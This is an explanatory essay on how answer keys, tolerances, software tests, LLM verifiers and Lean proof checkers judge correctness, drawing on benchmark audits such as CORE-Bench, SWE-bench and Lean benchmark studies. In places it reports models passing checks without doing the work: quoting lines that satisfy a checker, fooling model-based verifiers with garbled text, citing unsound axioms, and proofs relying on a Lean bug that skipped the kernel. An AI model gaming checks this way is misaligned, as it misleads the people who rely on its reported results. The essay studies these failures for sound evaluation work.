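When a text is ambiguous, a designer can have the check assume the most common reading or return no verdict. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026), a system that collects data on battery electrolytes, returns no verdict. Papers give the proportions of a solvent blend by volume, by mass or by number of molecules, and if the unit is unclear, the system records a flag instead of a converted value. This lowers coverage but keeps guesses out of the data. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can also be ambiguous. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which planted errors in models' reasoning, advises caution about its own unit results because many of its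 questions don't specify the unit of the answer.

### Wrong numbers with genuine quotes

Company accounts should be an easy case, because American companies publish them in a machine-readable format called XBRL as well as in a document for people. Each XBRL number has a tag for what it measures, the period it covers, its unit and how it was rounded (*Reclassified to Conform*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) used this data as the answer key for 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings. Ten open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, had to find each number in three pages of a filing. They returned the value, its scale (such as millions), the page and a word-for-word quote containing the number.

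An automatic checker passed an answer if it had the right format, cited a page the model had seen, quoted text that appeared on that page, and gave a value that appeared in the quote. Nandula then compared the answers with the key. In the basic set-up, 6,310 answers passed every check and 1,017 of them, about one in six, were wrong. For 73 of the wrong answers, the figure wasn't on the pages and the model should have said so. Of the other 944, 57% had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from another column or period on the right line.

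One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. The model Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but answered −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million. The answer passed because the quote was genuine and contained that number. Nandula suggests a stronger checker could also require the column heading and the statement of units.

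Telling models which check they had failed and letting them try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased that number. A model can satisfy the checker by finding a different line that happens to contain its wrong number.

The comparison with the answer key also depends on choices. Nandula ignores plus and minus signs because companies display negative numbers inconsistently, so a model that reports a loss as an equally large profit gets full marks. For 30 questions, the page with the answer doesn't state the unit, and leaving these out lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%. Fixed rules in the code sorted the errors into types, and Nandula planned to review the sorting manually but did not. The companies' own data can also be wrong. *Noise-Robust Financial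 Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites earlier research that found incorrect amounts and signs in it. Still, an AI assistant reviewed 400 of Nandula's answer-key values and judged all of them correct. The main finding, that most of the errors that pass are misread units or columns, would probably hold even if the key contained a modest number of mistakes.

### Too strict about form, too lenient about value

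In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open models simple word problems that expressed the same quantity in different ways, such as 8,230 and 8.23 × 10³. The prompt asked for a last line with a number and a unit. It did not mention that the program reading the answers accepted "1.494e4" but not "1.494 x 10^4". On problems with scientific notation, GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7%. After a fixed clean-up that mainly rewrote this notation, the same answers scored 98.8%. Someone who saw only the first score might think the model couldn't do arithmetic.

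The clean-up did not help Mistral Small 4 with units. It got 69.9% right when the problems gave quantities in a smaller unit than the answer required. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. The answer has the right format and dimension, so only a comparison with the correct value catches the mistake. Of the model's 301 wrong answers on these problems, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Two of the four problem templates produced nearly all of these, so the error rate may be very different on ordinary text.

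Programs that collect data from scientific papers make similar mistakes. *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) reports on a language model that extracted 1,861 entries with lattice constants, which describe the spacing of atoms in a crystal. In 21 of them, the model failed to convert nanometres to ångströms, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt, so the value was near 0.3 ångström, a tenth of what it should have been.

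*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) reports a much larger error. One physics paper plotted the square of a coupling, a number that measures how strongly particles interact. Sometimes both the model and the conversion program took the square root, and sometimes neither did, which put the results off by a factor of about 100 million. Dimensional analysis can't catch this error, because the coupling is a pure number and so is its square. The developers made the model return the values exactly as plotted, so that only the program converts them, and added a check that the values are a plausible size for the quantity.

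A plausibility check would probably also have caught the lattice constants of 0.3 ångström. But somebody has to choose the plausible range, and a narrow range can reject a correct but unexpected value. This matters less if the program sends unusual values to a person instead of deleting them.

### How close is close enough?

Even when the units agree, two correct values may differ because of rounding or measurement error, so a checker needs a tolerance, ε. If a is the answer and b the reference value, the two usual rules are:

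Absolute tolerance: |a − b| ≤ ε

Relative tolerance: |a − b| ≤ ε|b|

With ε = 0.001, the absolute and relative rules give different results for Anthropic's CORE-Bench example, where the answer is 96.12 and the expected value is 96.124991. The absolute rule rejects the answer because the difference is about 0.005. The relative rule accepts it because it allows a difference of 0.001 × 96.124991, or about 0.096.

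An absolute tolerance suits a machined part that has to fit a hole, where a tenth of a millimetre matters however long the part is. A relative tolerance is better for values of very different sizes, such as the revenues of a bakery and an oil company. But if the reference value is 0, only an answer of exactly 0 passes, and if it is a large whole number, a mathematical checker can accept an answer that is off by one. The result also depends on which number is the reference. With a tolerance of 10%, an answer of 100 passes against a reference of 111, but an answer of 111 fails against a reference of 100.

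Rounding both numbers first doesn't remove the choice. To two decimal places, 0.4449 and 0.4451 become 0.44 and 0.45, although they differ by only 0.0002. The number 96.125 becomes 96.13 under the rule most people learn at school and 96.12 in Python, which rounds ties to the even digit.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on real-world calculations, describes strict rounding and unit normalisation as "deterministic verification" and finds that rounding and arithmetic mistakes are the main types of error. Under a looser rule, some of those rounding mistakes would presumably have counted as correct. Data-extraction studies tend to be more lenient. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) converts the two values being compared to common units, then allows a tolerance on numbers such as a solar cell's efficiency. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026)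 treats a discrepancy of 0.67% as within its tolerance, but a limit of 0.5% would have made it an error. Either limit could be reasonable, depending on what the data is for.

### The regrading of CORE-Bench

The designers of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research, knew that some of the results it asks about vary between runs, so they ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. The code in Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a later study by members of the same team, computes such an interval as

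mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation and t comes from a statistical table. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval is the mean plus or minus about 5 standard deviations. If the runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, any answer from about 0.77 to 0.87 passes.

If all three runs give 96.124991, however, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. According to *CORE-Bench* (2024), only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the numerical answers among the other 164, the rule accepted only an exact match, although it was meant to allow for small differences. Such differences still occur because computers round at each step of a calculation, and a different processor or software version can change the last digits.

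Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% for two reasons, which the benchmark's team described in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. First, Nicholas Carlini replaced the scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and reads files, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which raised the score to 78% under the original grading. The team then raised it to 95% by checking the model's answers by hand, marking eight tasks correct that the grader had failed, and removing one task that needed a dataset no longer online. The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 percentage points and the grading for 17.

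The counts don't quite add up. A score of 78% is 35 of 45 tasks. With one task removed, eight more passes would make 43 of 44, or 98%, but the reported figure matches 42 of 44, perhaps because the removed task had originally passed. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives both the automatic score and the manually validated score, so readers can see how much regrading changes the result.

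The eight regraded tasks included both floating-point errors, where the answer differed from the key only in its last digits, and underspecified questions, where the agent had chosen a valid interpretation that the designers did not expect. The announcement doesn't say how many there were of each. Nadgir and colleagues later found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and sorted them by type:

| Problem | Tasks | Example | Would a tolerance fix it? |
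| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading error | 7 | The key has a rounded accuracy from a figure, and the agent reports the unrounded one from a text file | Sometimes |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which dataset | No |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The agent has to download data from a dead link | No |
| Wrong key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value, and the key has the lowest | No |

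This doesn't give a separate count of floating-point errors either, because the seven grading errors also include rounding, unexpected methods and questions with several right answers. Floating-point errors do have a separate remedy. The team now accepts answers within the default tolerance of a standard comparison function, which is roughly 0.001% of the value. This allows for differences in the last digits, but 96.12 would still be marked wrong when the key is 96.124991. Another new rule covers the opposite case, where the answer is unrounded and the key is rounded.

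For ambiguous questions, the team sometimes accepts several answers. The answer to one question is a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, but the code produces three that fit the description, so all three now pass. This is fair to an agent that read the question differently, but an agent that picked the wrong number by mistake also passes.

The December regrading corrected only answers that had been wrongly failed, so it could only raise the score. When Nadgir and colleagues also examined the passes, they found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without reproducing the research. For example, an agent could guess the label of a blue line because a common plotting program always uses its colours in the same order. They removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 90%. The two versions contain different tasks,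 so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier 95% was probably a little high.

The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because early agents were weak. When the benchmark came out, the best score was around 20%. If a grader wrongly fails eight tasks out of 45, a model that can solve a fifth of the tasks loses about 4 percentage points on average, while one that can solve all of them loses about 18.

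### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a unit error that required no interpretation to detect. A written specification required files describing the spacecraft's thruster firings to give the impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds. The contractor's software gave it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings, and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere.

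Dimensional analysis would have missed the error because both units measure impulse. But a program that compared the unit in the files with the one in the specification would have caught it, without anyone having to decide what the author meant. If the files contained only bare numbers, engineers could still have tested the software on a firing of known strength, and a result off by a factor of 4.45 would have failed under any sensible tolerance.

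## Do answer keys, software tests and proof checkers settle correctness?

AI researchers use automatic checks on a large scale. They compare a model's solution to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run its code against software tests, and pass its proofs to a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. Nobody has to give an opinion when these checks run, so people usually regard them as the most objective there are. But somebody has to write the key, the tests or the theorem beforehand, and a model can satisfy what that person wrote without doing what they wanted, or fail the check despite doing what they wanted.

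### Comparing an answer with a key

Suppose the answer key for a probability question lists 1/2 and a model ends its response with "The probability is therefore `\frac{1}{2}`." The fraction is written in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use. An answer checker extracts the fraction, then normalises it by removing stray spaces and punctuation and converting the LaTeX to a plain 1/2. If the two strings match, the answer passes. An answer of 0.5 still wouldn't match, so many checkers also compare numerical values, usually within a tolerance.

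Algebraic answers need symbolic comparison. If the answer key has (x + 1)² and the model's answer is x² + 2x + 1, a computer algebra program subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to 0. If it succeeds, the expressions are equal, but if it fails, they may be different or the program may not have found the right simplification. The designer has to set a time limit and decide what verdict to give when it runs out.

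Symbolic comparison ignores the form of an answer, even when the form is what is being tested. If the task is to factor x² − 1, the key will be (x − 1)(x + 1). A model that answers "x² − 1" has not factored anything, but it passes because the difference between its answer and the key is 0. A string comparison would reject that answer, but it would also reject (x + 1)(x − 1), which is as correct as the key.

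### Four checkers on the same answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four answer checkers on 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them created for the test. Xin rewrote the answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. A checker that rejects the rewritten answer has made a mistake, so nobody needs to judge the case by hand. Xin also made changes that alter the meaning, such as adding 1, to see whether the checkers would accept wrong answers. The test used 43 kinds of change and produced 307,420 verdicts.

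Two of the checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. One looks for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. Xin also tested a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math family and a reference program that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one.

| Checker | Accepted, within its declared scope | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
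| --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Reference program | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin's main result is the range in the middle column, from 53.8% to 95.2%. Each rate covers only the kinds of answer that the checker claims to handle, although the paper describes the range as a spread on identical inputs. The last column, calculated from Xin's results for each kind of answer, compares all four checkers on the same rewrites. In that comparison, the plain configuration does even worse and the string normaliser no longer comes first.

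Math-Verify's two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. That figure includes 8,313 rewrites outside the plain configuration's scope, most of which the plain configuration rejected. Without them, the rate is about 36%, still very high for two configurations of the same library. According to Xin, researchers almost never report which configuration they used.

The LaTeX configuration's mistakes were mostly trivial. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it, and 93% of its failures involved only spaces, line breaks or punctuation. That share is high partly because half of the rewrites in the test changed only these things. But the configuration rejected 37% of those rewrites, so the weakness is real, though it should be easy to fix.

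The reference program never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but its acceptance rate is below 100% because it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, usually when it couldn't parse the answer. It also accepted some wrong answers, because its numerical step allows a relative difference of 0.0001, so 10,001 passes when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected all those it returned a verdict on when the correct answer was smaller. That tolerance might suit a physical measurement, but being off by one is a typical mistake in a counting problem.

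### Defects and ambiguous specifications

Xin calls a rejection a defect only if the checker's developers claim that it handles that kind of answer. A string normaliser designed for answers that another program has already extracted isn't defective when it fails on one still wrapped in \boxed{}. Xin also treats some kinds of answer as ambiguous for every checker. Whether "5 cm" matches a key that says "5" depends on the specification, and the designers evidently had different requirements. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted every answer followed by a unit, while the plain configuration accepted half. The LaTeX configuration also accepted every answer in scientific notation, and the plain configuration accepted none.

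Xin acknowledges that these assignments are "a judgement call" and published them so that others can contest them. The treatment of unreduced fractions deserves a challenge. Xin counts 12/36 as an equivalent rewrite of 1/3, but elsewhere in the paper lists unreduced fractions among "mathematical non-equivalences". A teacher who asked for lowest terms would agree with the second description. The string normaliser rejects every unreduced fraction and every set and interval, but Xin places all of these outside the normaliser's scope. Counting them as failures lowers the normaliser's score from 95% to 87%.

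The choice of test answers also affects the ranking. Without the made-up answers, the reference program leads the string normaliser by 88.3% to 87.8% within their declared scopes, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

The audit doesn't estimate how many marks any model loses. Nobody knows how often real answers contain the punctuation that Xin added, and a model that always puts its answer in the expected format might lose none.

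### Rules or a language model?

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on real answers. They collected 8,000 solutions that four models wrote to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels in a check of 1,000 solutions (kappa of 0.93).

The team first tested rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, which apply hand-written rules like those above. When these accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest collection. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. Many rules treat "3 hours" and "180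 minutes" as different answers.

A model-based verifier is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the answer key. Huang and colleagues gave several of these verifiers only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The best one, a small model trained for the task, accepted 86% of the correct answers in that set, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

These verifiers are much easier to fool. The researchers constructed responses made of empty characters or garbled text, and all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were prone to accept them. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were more resistant. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict its resistance to these tricks. That resistance matters most when a model is trained against the verifier, because the model can discover such tricks during training.

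The best way to score a finished model seems to be to run the rules first and have a language model check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still right. But if the answer key is wrong, both the rules and the language model will reject the right answer.

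### Software tests and the fix their author had in mind

A software test runs code and checks whether the result matches what the test's author expected. Many tests in AI benchmarks come from real projects. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a user's description of a bug or missing feature. A programmer later resolved the issue in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its fix has to pass the tests that came with the pull request without breaking older ones.

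The programmer wrote those tests to check one particular fix. They may require details that nobody could work out from the issue, or fail to check something the issue plainly requires.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

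| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue doesn't mention |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only one |
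| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model often failed. That is 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. One of its reasons is that the projects had accepted the original fixes. That is good evidence that those fixes work, but not that the tests would accept a different fix that works equally well.

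When a model passes the tests for a flawed problem, it may be relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, so its training data probably included the later version. The tests worked as written, but they rewarded the model for remembering that version.

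Deciding whether a software test is broken also requires judgment, and reviewers can disagree. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

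### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge a change, which means adding it to the official code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' merge rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been good enough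 to merge.

Besides objecting to style, the maintainers found that some changes that had passed every test failed to solve the problem or broke other code. METR's *Research Update* describes a smaller comparison with the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. When METR's staff examined four of the passing solutions, none was ready to merge, and one did not implement the main function correctly. They estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average.

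The maintainers' verdicts are fallible too, since they would have rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. The 68% they approved comes from only 47 changes, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its margins of error. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools, and the models could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The study covers models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is limited evidence about the models of late 2026. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain entirely, especially since the human changes went through the same review.

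METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes to 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI found narrow tests in over a third of the problems it audited. Both findings can be right, because a narrow test rejects no good work when the model's fix is bad anyway, and because OpenAI concentrated on the problems where flaws were most likely.

### FrontierCode and unstated requirements

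Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure the maintainers' standard directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a model may change, or require the tests it writes to fail on the old, broken code. Language models grade softer qualities such as readability. The maintainers also decide which criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

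In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaves exactly like the approved version, but the solution fails because, according to the maintainer, someone might later change where the function sends warnings, which would split the lines of this one between different places. Many programmers would agree, but some would merge the change with a comment or not mind at all.

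Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its tasks have 43% more blockers and put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a model should infer. For example, a model that fixes a bug in one place should notice the same bug in similar code. The score of Claude Opus 5.5, the top model in the launch comparison, fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. The tasks are also larger and come from more projects, so the stricter criteria may not be the main cause of the drops.

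In its audits, OpenAI treated a test for unstated behaviour as a flaw, whereas Cognition treats testing for it as a central purpose of the benchmark. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have inferred the requirement. A programmer clearly could not infer a function name that appears nowhere, and fairly clearly could infer that an identical bug a few lines away also needs fixing. Many requirements fall between these two, and somebody has to decide for each task whether the requirement could be inferred.

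Cognition's maintainers are probably a better guide to which changes are acceptable than tests scraped from old pull requests. But a benchmark based on whether "the maintainer" would merge a change assumes a stable answer, and METR's 68% figure suggests that the answer varies even for good changes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Some of those changes corrected subtle errors, so the benchmark's standard is at least partly higher than the projects' own. Lu and colleagues also claim 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks, but in one place they apply the figure only to wrong solutions that pass, and in another to all misclassifications.

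### Graders for office work

Similar tests are now used for office tasks. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) criticise two graders from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. The researchers work at Scale AI, which builds its own graders.

In one task, an agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with a reference file and gives either 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues present this as a flaw in the grading, but the scores are weak evidence of one. The stronger model may have made a mistake, and someone who needs a correct checklist may have no use for one that is nearly correct. However, all-or-nothing marking does hide how much of the work an agent got right.

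The other example is more convincing. In a meeting-scheduling task, an agent that succeeds except for a minor formatting change or a slightly wrong time scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. If the description is accurate, the grader rejects some acceptable work. But two tasks are too few to show how common such problems are in OSWorld 2.0.

The researchers found stronger evidence when they tested their own graders. They had coding models write 603 graders, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the reference document to a wrong one. No grader failed the altered document. In 25 cases it still got full marks. In the other 13 the grader detected the error, but the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it was a weighted average of all the items checked. A grader that gives a perfect answer full marks may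 therefore still pass a useless one.

### What the Lean kernel certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, regardless of how long the proof is or who or what wrote it. This is a stronger guarantee than any answer key or set of software tests provides.

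A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 is less than n for every n. But if someone writes this in Lean for the natural numbers, which start at 0, the statement is false when n is 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 0 − 1 is 0, and no model can prove the statement. Lean also defines division by 0 as 0, which can make a formula hold or fail in cases its author never considered.

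Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for errors in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs produced 4,833 findings, but not all of them are distinct errors. Most are warnings, such as a division with no nearby check that the divisor isn't 0. Some are false alarms, and the same problem can appear several times because the programs examined 13 versions of the five benchmarks. The researchers had machine-checkable proof of a defect in 398 cases. Of these, 208 are in ProverBench, mostly because its files contain unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a model could "solve" a problem by citing one.

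Other mismatches don't involve Lean's arithmetic:

- One translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal, so a model had only half of the work to do.
- An early CombiBench problem defined N as the smallest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period. Lean can trivially prove that one is, presumably because 0 counts. No N satisfies the condition, and from an impossible condition a model can prove anything.
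- A ProverBench problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy was wrong before anyone translated it. With u = y − 2x, the solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the problem has u and x the wrong way round.

The last error is easy to confirm. If u = 2 and x = 1, then y = 4, and both sides of the equation equal 16. Swapping the values gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

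These defects can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Two models had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but after the corrections one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' pass rates on ProofNet, another of the benchmarks. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, a total score can look reasonable.

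Finding the mismatches takes judgment, and language models aren't yet good at it. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its flags were right. Its flags are useful for deciding what a mathematician should read first, but they can't replace the mathematician's reading.

### Famous theorems and hundreds of new ones

A gap between the formal and informal statements can also affect research. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved the formal version of a problem from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found a simple proof because the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. The proof is correct, but it doesn't answer the original question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the ability to find such proofs also makes AI useful for detecting bad translations, since a surprisingly easy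 proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog about using Lean in mathematics, argues that Lean code is important evidence that a paper is correct, but not a guarantee. If an AI wrote the code, a reader needs to run some tests before relying on it. By mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. The three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code.

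The theorems that pass the kernel are proved as stated. For some 325 papers, someone still has to confirm that each file contains the theorem claimed in its paper and adds no axioms of its own. This is much easier for some theorems than for others. The Riemann hypothesis, which an AI-written Lean proof settled in November 2026, is short and famous, so many mathematicians can tell whether the formal version is right. A new theorem may rest on a dozen new definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem's meaning.

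People also have to trust the software. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without the normal kernel check, and at least three of the proofs reported for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found several bugs in the kernel and other Lean checkers during 2026. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to, and DeepSeek's model may have found its bug by trial and error. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independent checkers, because they are unlikely to share a mistake. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians also used Breitner's formally verified checker, con-leche. Better software can reduce doubt about whether a checker works without anyone having to interpret anything, unlike doubt about what a statement means.

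### Which check leaves the least to judge?

Formal proofs leave the least to judgment once the check has run. If the checker accepts a proof, nobody needs to evaluate the argument, which may be thousands of lines long, so readers can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. If the checker rejects it, the theorem may still be true, because only that proof has failed.

If an answer key is right and the answer is a number or a short expression, a pass from a well-designed set of rules is nearly conclusive, as Huang and colleagues' 99% figure shows. A fail is much less reliable, but a person can usually settle it in a minute by comparing the two expressions. A correct final answer also doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound, which matters more to a teacher or a mathematician than to someone who only needs the number.

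Of the three checks, software tests leave the most to judgment. They try a program on only a few of the inputs it might receive, so a pass is weak evidence that it handles the others, and no evidence that the code is readable or easy to change. A program may fail because it is wrong or because its author gave a function a different name from the one the test uses. Somebody has to read the code to find out which, and METR's experience with the merged changes suggests that a second reader might disagree.

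This order holds in typical cases but has exceptions. A whole-number answer to a clear question takes less judgment to check than a formal theorem full of unfamiliar definitions. A sorting program is easier to test than most software because people agree on what "sorted" means.

Programmers can check code more rigorously by proving it correct instead of testing it, but they still have to write down what the code should do. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

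## How does calling a judgment objective distort reported reliability?

A company that checks 1,000 citations usually publishes the result as one percentage, such as "90% supported". Readers who think the check is objective will take this as the share of citations that really are supported. The published figure can differ from the true share because the check makes mistakes, because some citations have no single right verdict, or because the company left out the ones it couldn't decide. Any accuracy figure the company gives for its check depends on the labels it used and on whether its second opinions were independent. The size of each distortion can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

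### Treating the check as free of errors

Suppose a share π of the citations are right. The check's sensitivity, Se, is the share of right citations that it accepts, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Citations can pass in two ways. The check correctly accepts Se·π of the total and mistakenly accepts (1 − Sp)(1 − π), so

observed pass rate = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

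Solving for π gives

π = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong citations equally often.

Suppose 90% of citations pass a check that accepts 98% of correct citations (Se = 0.98) and rejects 60% of wrong ones (Sp = 0.60). The true share of correct citations, π, is then 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. Out of 1,000 citations, about 862 are correct, and the check accepts 845 of them. The other 138 are wrong, and it accepts 55 of those. The pass rate is only about four points higher than the true share of correct citations, but about 14% of citations are wrong instead of the 10% it implies, which matters more to someone who has to find and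 fix them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In their main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw score is too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above 75%. If a system's true accuracy rose from 50% to 95%, its raw score would rise from 60% to 87%, understating the 45-point improvement by 18 points.

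The correction needs good estimates of Se and Sp, which come from a sample that people have labelled. If 86% of the citations are right, a sample of 200 contains only about 28 wrong ones. If the specificity measured on those 28 is 0.60, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.78, and the corrected figure then ranges from 80% to 89%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in Sp, Se and the pass rate. They also show how many right and wrong items to include in the labelled sample to make the interval as short as possible.

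Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. With the same Se and Sp, an observed pass rate of 99% would imply that 102% of the citations are right. This can happen by chance, or because Se and Sp come from easier or harder material than the check is now grading.

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right verdict, or that some procedure has settled their disagreements. The correction can therefore remove the judge's errors relative to the human labels, but it can't show whether the labels are right or whether a right label exists.

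### Forcing contested items into one class

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 citations pass on every reasonable reading of the rule, 150 pass on some readings, and 150 pass on none. The result is a range:

lowest possible pass rate = 700 / 1,000 = 70%
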